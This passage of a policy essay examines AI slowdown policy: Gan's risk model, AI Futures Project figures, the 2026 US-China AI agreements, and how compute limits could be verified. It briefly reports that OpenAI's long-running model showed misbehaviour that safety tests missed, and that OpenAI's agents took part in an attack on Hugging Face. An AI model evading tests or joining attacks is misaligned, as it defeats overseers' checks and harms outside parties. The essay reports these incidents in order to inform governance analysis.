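A regulator that knew safety research was at least as productive as the scenario assumes could let a company work exclusively on safety for only 7.5 months and then give customers about 39 per cent of its computing power. Customers would lose 4.1 per cent of services over five years, though still about half of those in the first two years, and a risk of about 8 per cent would remain. Measuring the productivity of safety research could therefore preserve many services that customers would otherwise lose.

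Slowing down can also increase the risk. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, a version of the minimum-shares rule raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, and a version of the older-models rule raises it by 16.8 points. Both keep dangerous models in use for longer without making them safer. This supports Amodei's view that a delay helps little unless developers use it well.

None of these figures was measured. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the year that a rival would need all come from the AI Futures Project, which offered its risk figures "for the sake of example". Gan calls the scenario's magnitudes "judgments, not estimates", and cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. If the full-speed risk were 10 per cent, the same proportional fall in hazard would leave a risk of about 0.6 per cent. Customers would still lose 13 per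 cent of five-year services, but the risk would fall by about nine percentage points instead of 67.

The model also assumes that companies obey, that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts, and that early safety research keeps protecting later AI models. OpenAI's experience with its long-running AI model gives reason to doubt the third assumption, because tests designed for less persistent models missed its misbehaviour. If half of the safety knowledge became useless as AI models improved, the two-phase policy would achieve its promised results only if research were more productive than the scenario assumes.

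### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The deadline in Gan's model exists because a rival might not wait. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by slowing down alone, but that an international agreement could gain years or decades. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026, but neither country is known to have accepted a limit on development.

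After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) put the September agreement in writing. It listed a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Nothing on China's list restricts what either country may build. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

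The incident channel could still be valuable. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, a quick explanation might prevent China from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack.

The results of the November meeting in Shenzhen are less definite. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to set up minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America noted that no written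 statement released after the talks included this agreement. Even if both countries keep to the military agreement, it will not slow the development of more capable models.

The United States had also tightened restrictions on exporting AI chips to China just before the meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the dispute over chips remains unresolved. Chip controls help the United States keep a lead it could use to work on safety, but they also give China a reason to suspect that an agreement to slow down is meant to keep China behind. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while maintaining the controls, but it is unclear whether China would accept both.

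### How could anyone verify a slowdown?

In the example with two distrustful developers, each would wait if it could be sure that the other was waiting. That assurance is fairly practical between American companies. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with extensive access to a company, backed by protection for whistle-blowers, could check how it uses its computing power. Gan notes that outsiders can detect large amounts of computing power and distinguish training from serving customers, but find it harder to tell safety research from work on making models more capable.

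Two governments would need stronger evidence, because a state can build secret data centres and tamper with equipment. The AI Futures Project suggests hardware that monitors the traffic between chips, but somebody would first have to develop and install it. Without such preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips to reassure the other.

Cheating gives a country a bigger advantage when limits are strict. If an agreement lets each country use 5 per cent of its computing power to make AI more capable, a country that secretly uses another 5 per cent doubles its effort. If the limit is 50 per cent, the same amount of cheating increases its effort by only a tenth. Inspectors could tolerate some hidden computing power under a mild slowdown, but they would have to find almost all of it under a near-total pause. This is the strongest basis for Hodak's worry about a surveillance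 state, although inspectors would need to watch large data centres rather than every citizen's computer.

An agreement could also collapse. Like Bostrom, the AI Futures Project fears that AI could then advance very fast, because countries would have a lot of unused computing power. Its longer plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard.
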